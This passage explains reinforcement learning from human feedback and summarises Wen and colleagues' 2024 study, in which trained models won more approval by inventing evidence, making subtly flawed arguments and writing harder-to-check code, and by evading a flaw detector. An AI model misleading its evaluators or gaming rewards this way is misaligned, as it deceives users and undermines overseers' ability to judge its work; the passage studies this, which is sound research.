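Annotators also influence models by rating their answers. Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
3. An algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that it writes answers with higher scores.

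In the standard version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will split evenly between them. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that 73% will choose A. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without more human work. But it learns to predict raters' choices, whether or not they are correct. If raters who can't tell which answer is true tend to pick the one with more references, the reward model will give higher scores to answers with references, including invented ones.

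*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires checking, and that collectors of preference ratings skip this step because it is expensive. At Niwa and colleagues' prices, checking a 20-claim answer would take one person an hour and cost $50, and comparing two answers would double both the time and the cost.

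### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training a model on human feedback makes its answers more accurate or only more convincing. In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a short computer program.

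For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of a small Llama 2 model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming there weren't enough human ratings, so the researchers imitated a human rater by rewarding any program that passed its two easiest tests. They chose this rule because they had noticed that people tested a program with only two or three simple inputs.

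The researchers then recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who could program. For each task, these evaluators judged answers to 250 questions, without knowing which answers came from before training and which from after. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

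| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training in all three cases, but the models were hardly more accurate. In programming, the approval rate and the share of wrong judgements both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. In the first reading test, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

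The evaluators' comments help explain why. The trained reading models picked out or invented evidence for wrong answers and made consistent arguments with subtle flaws. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that could almost perfectly recognise a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance here.

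These numbers may not apply directly to commercial chatbots. The models were small even for 2024, with seven billion parameters each, and a more capable model might more easily raise its score by giving correct answers. The programming result also depends on a reward that used only two tests per problem, out of an average of 34. Rewarding programs only for passing every test would remove much of the incentive to write code that merely looks correct.

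The evaluators also had too little time to read the whole passage. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, and they had time for only a fifth of it. With more time they would probably have caught more wrong answers. However, the judgements behind the first reward model came from people who had no time limit, and the model trained on them still became much better at getting wrong answers approved.
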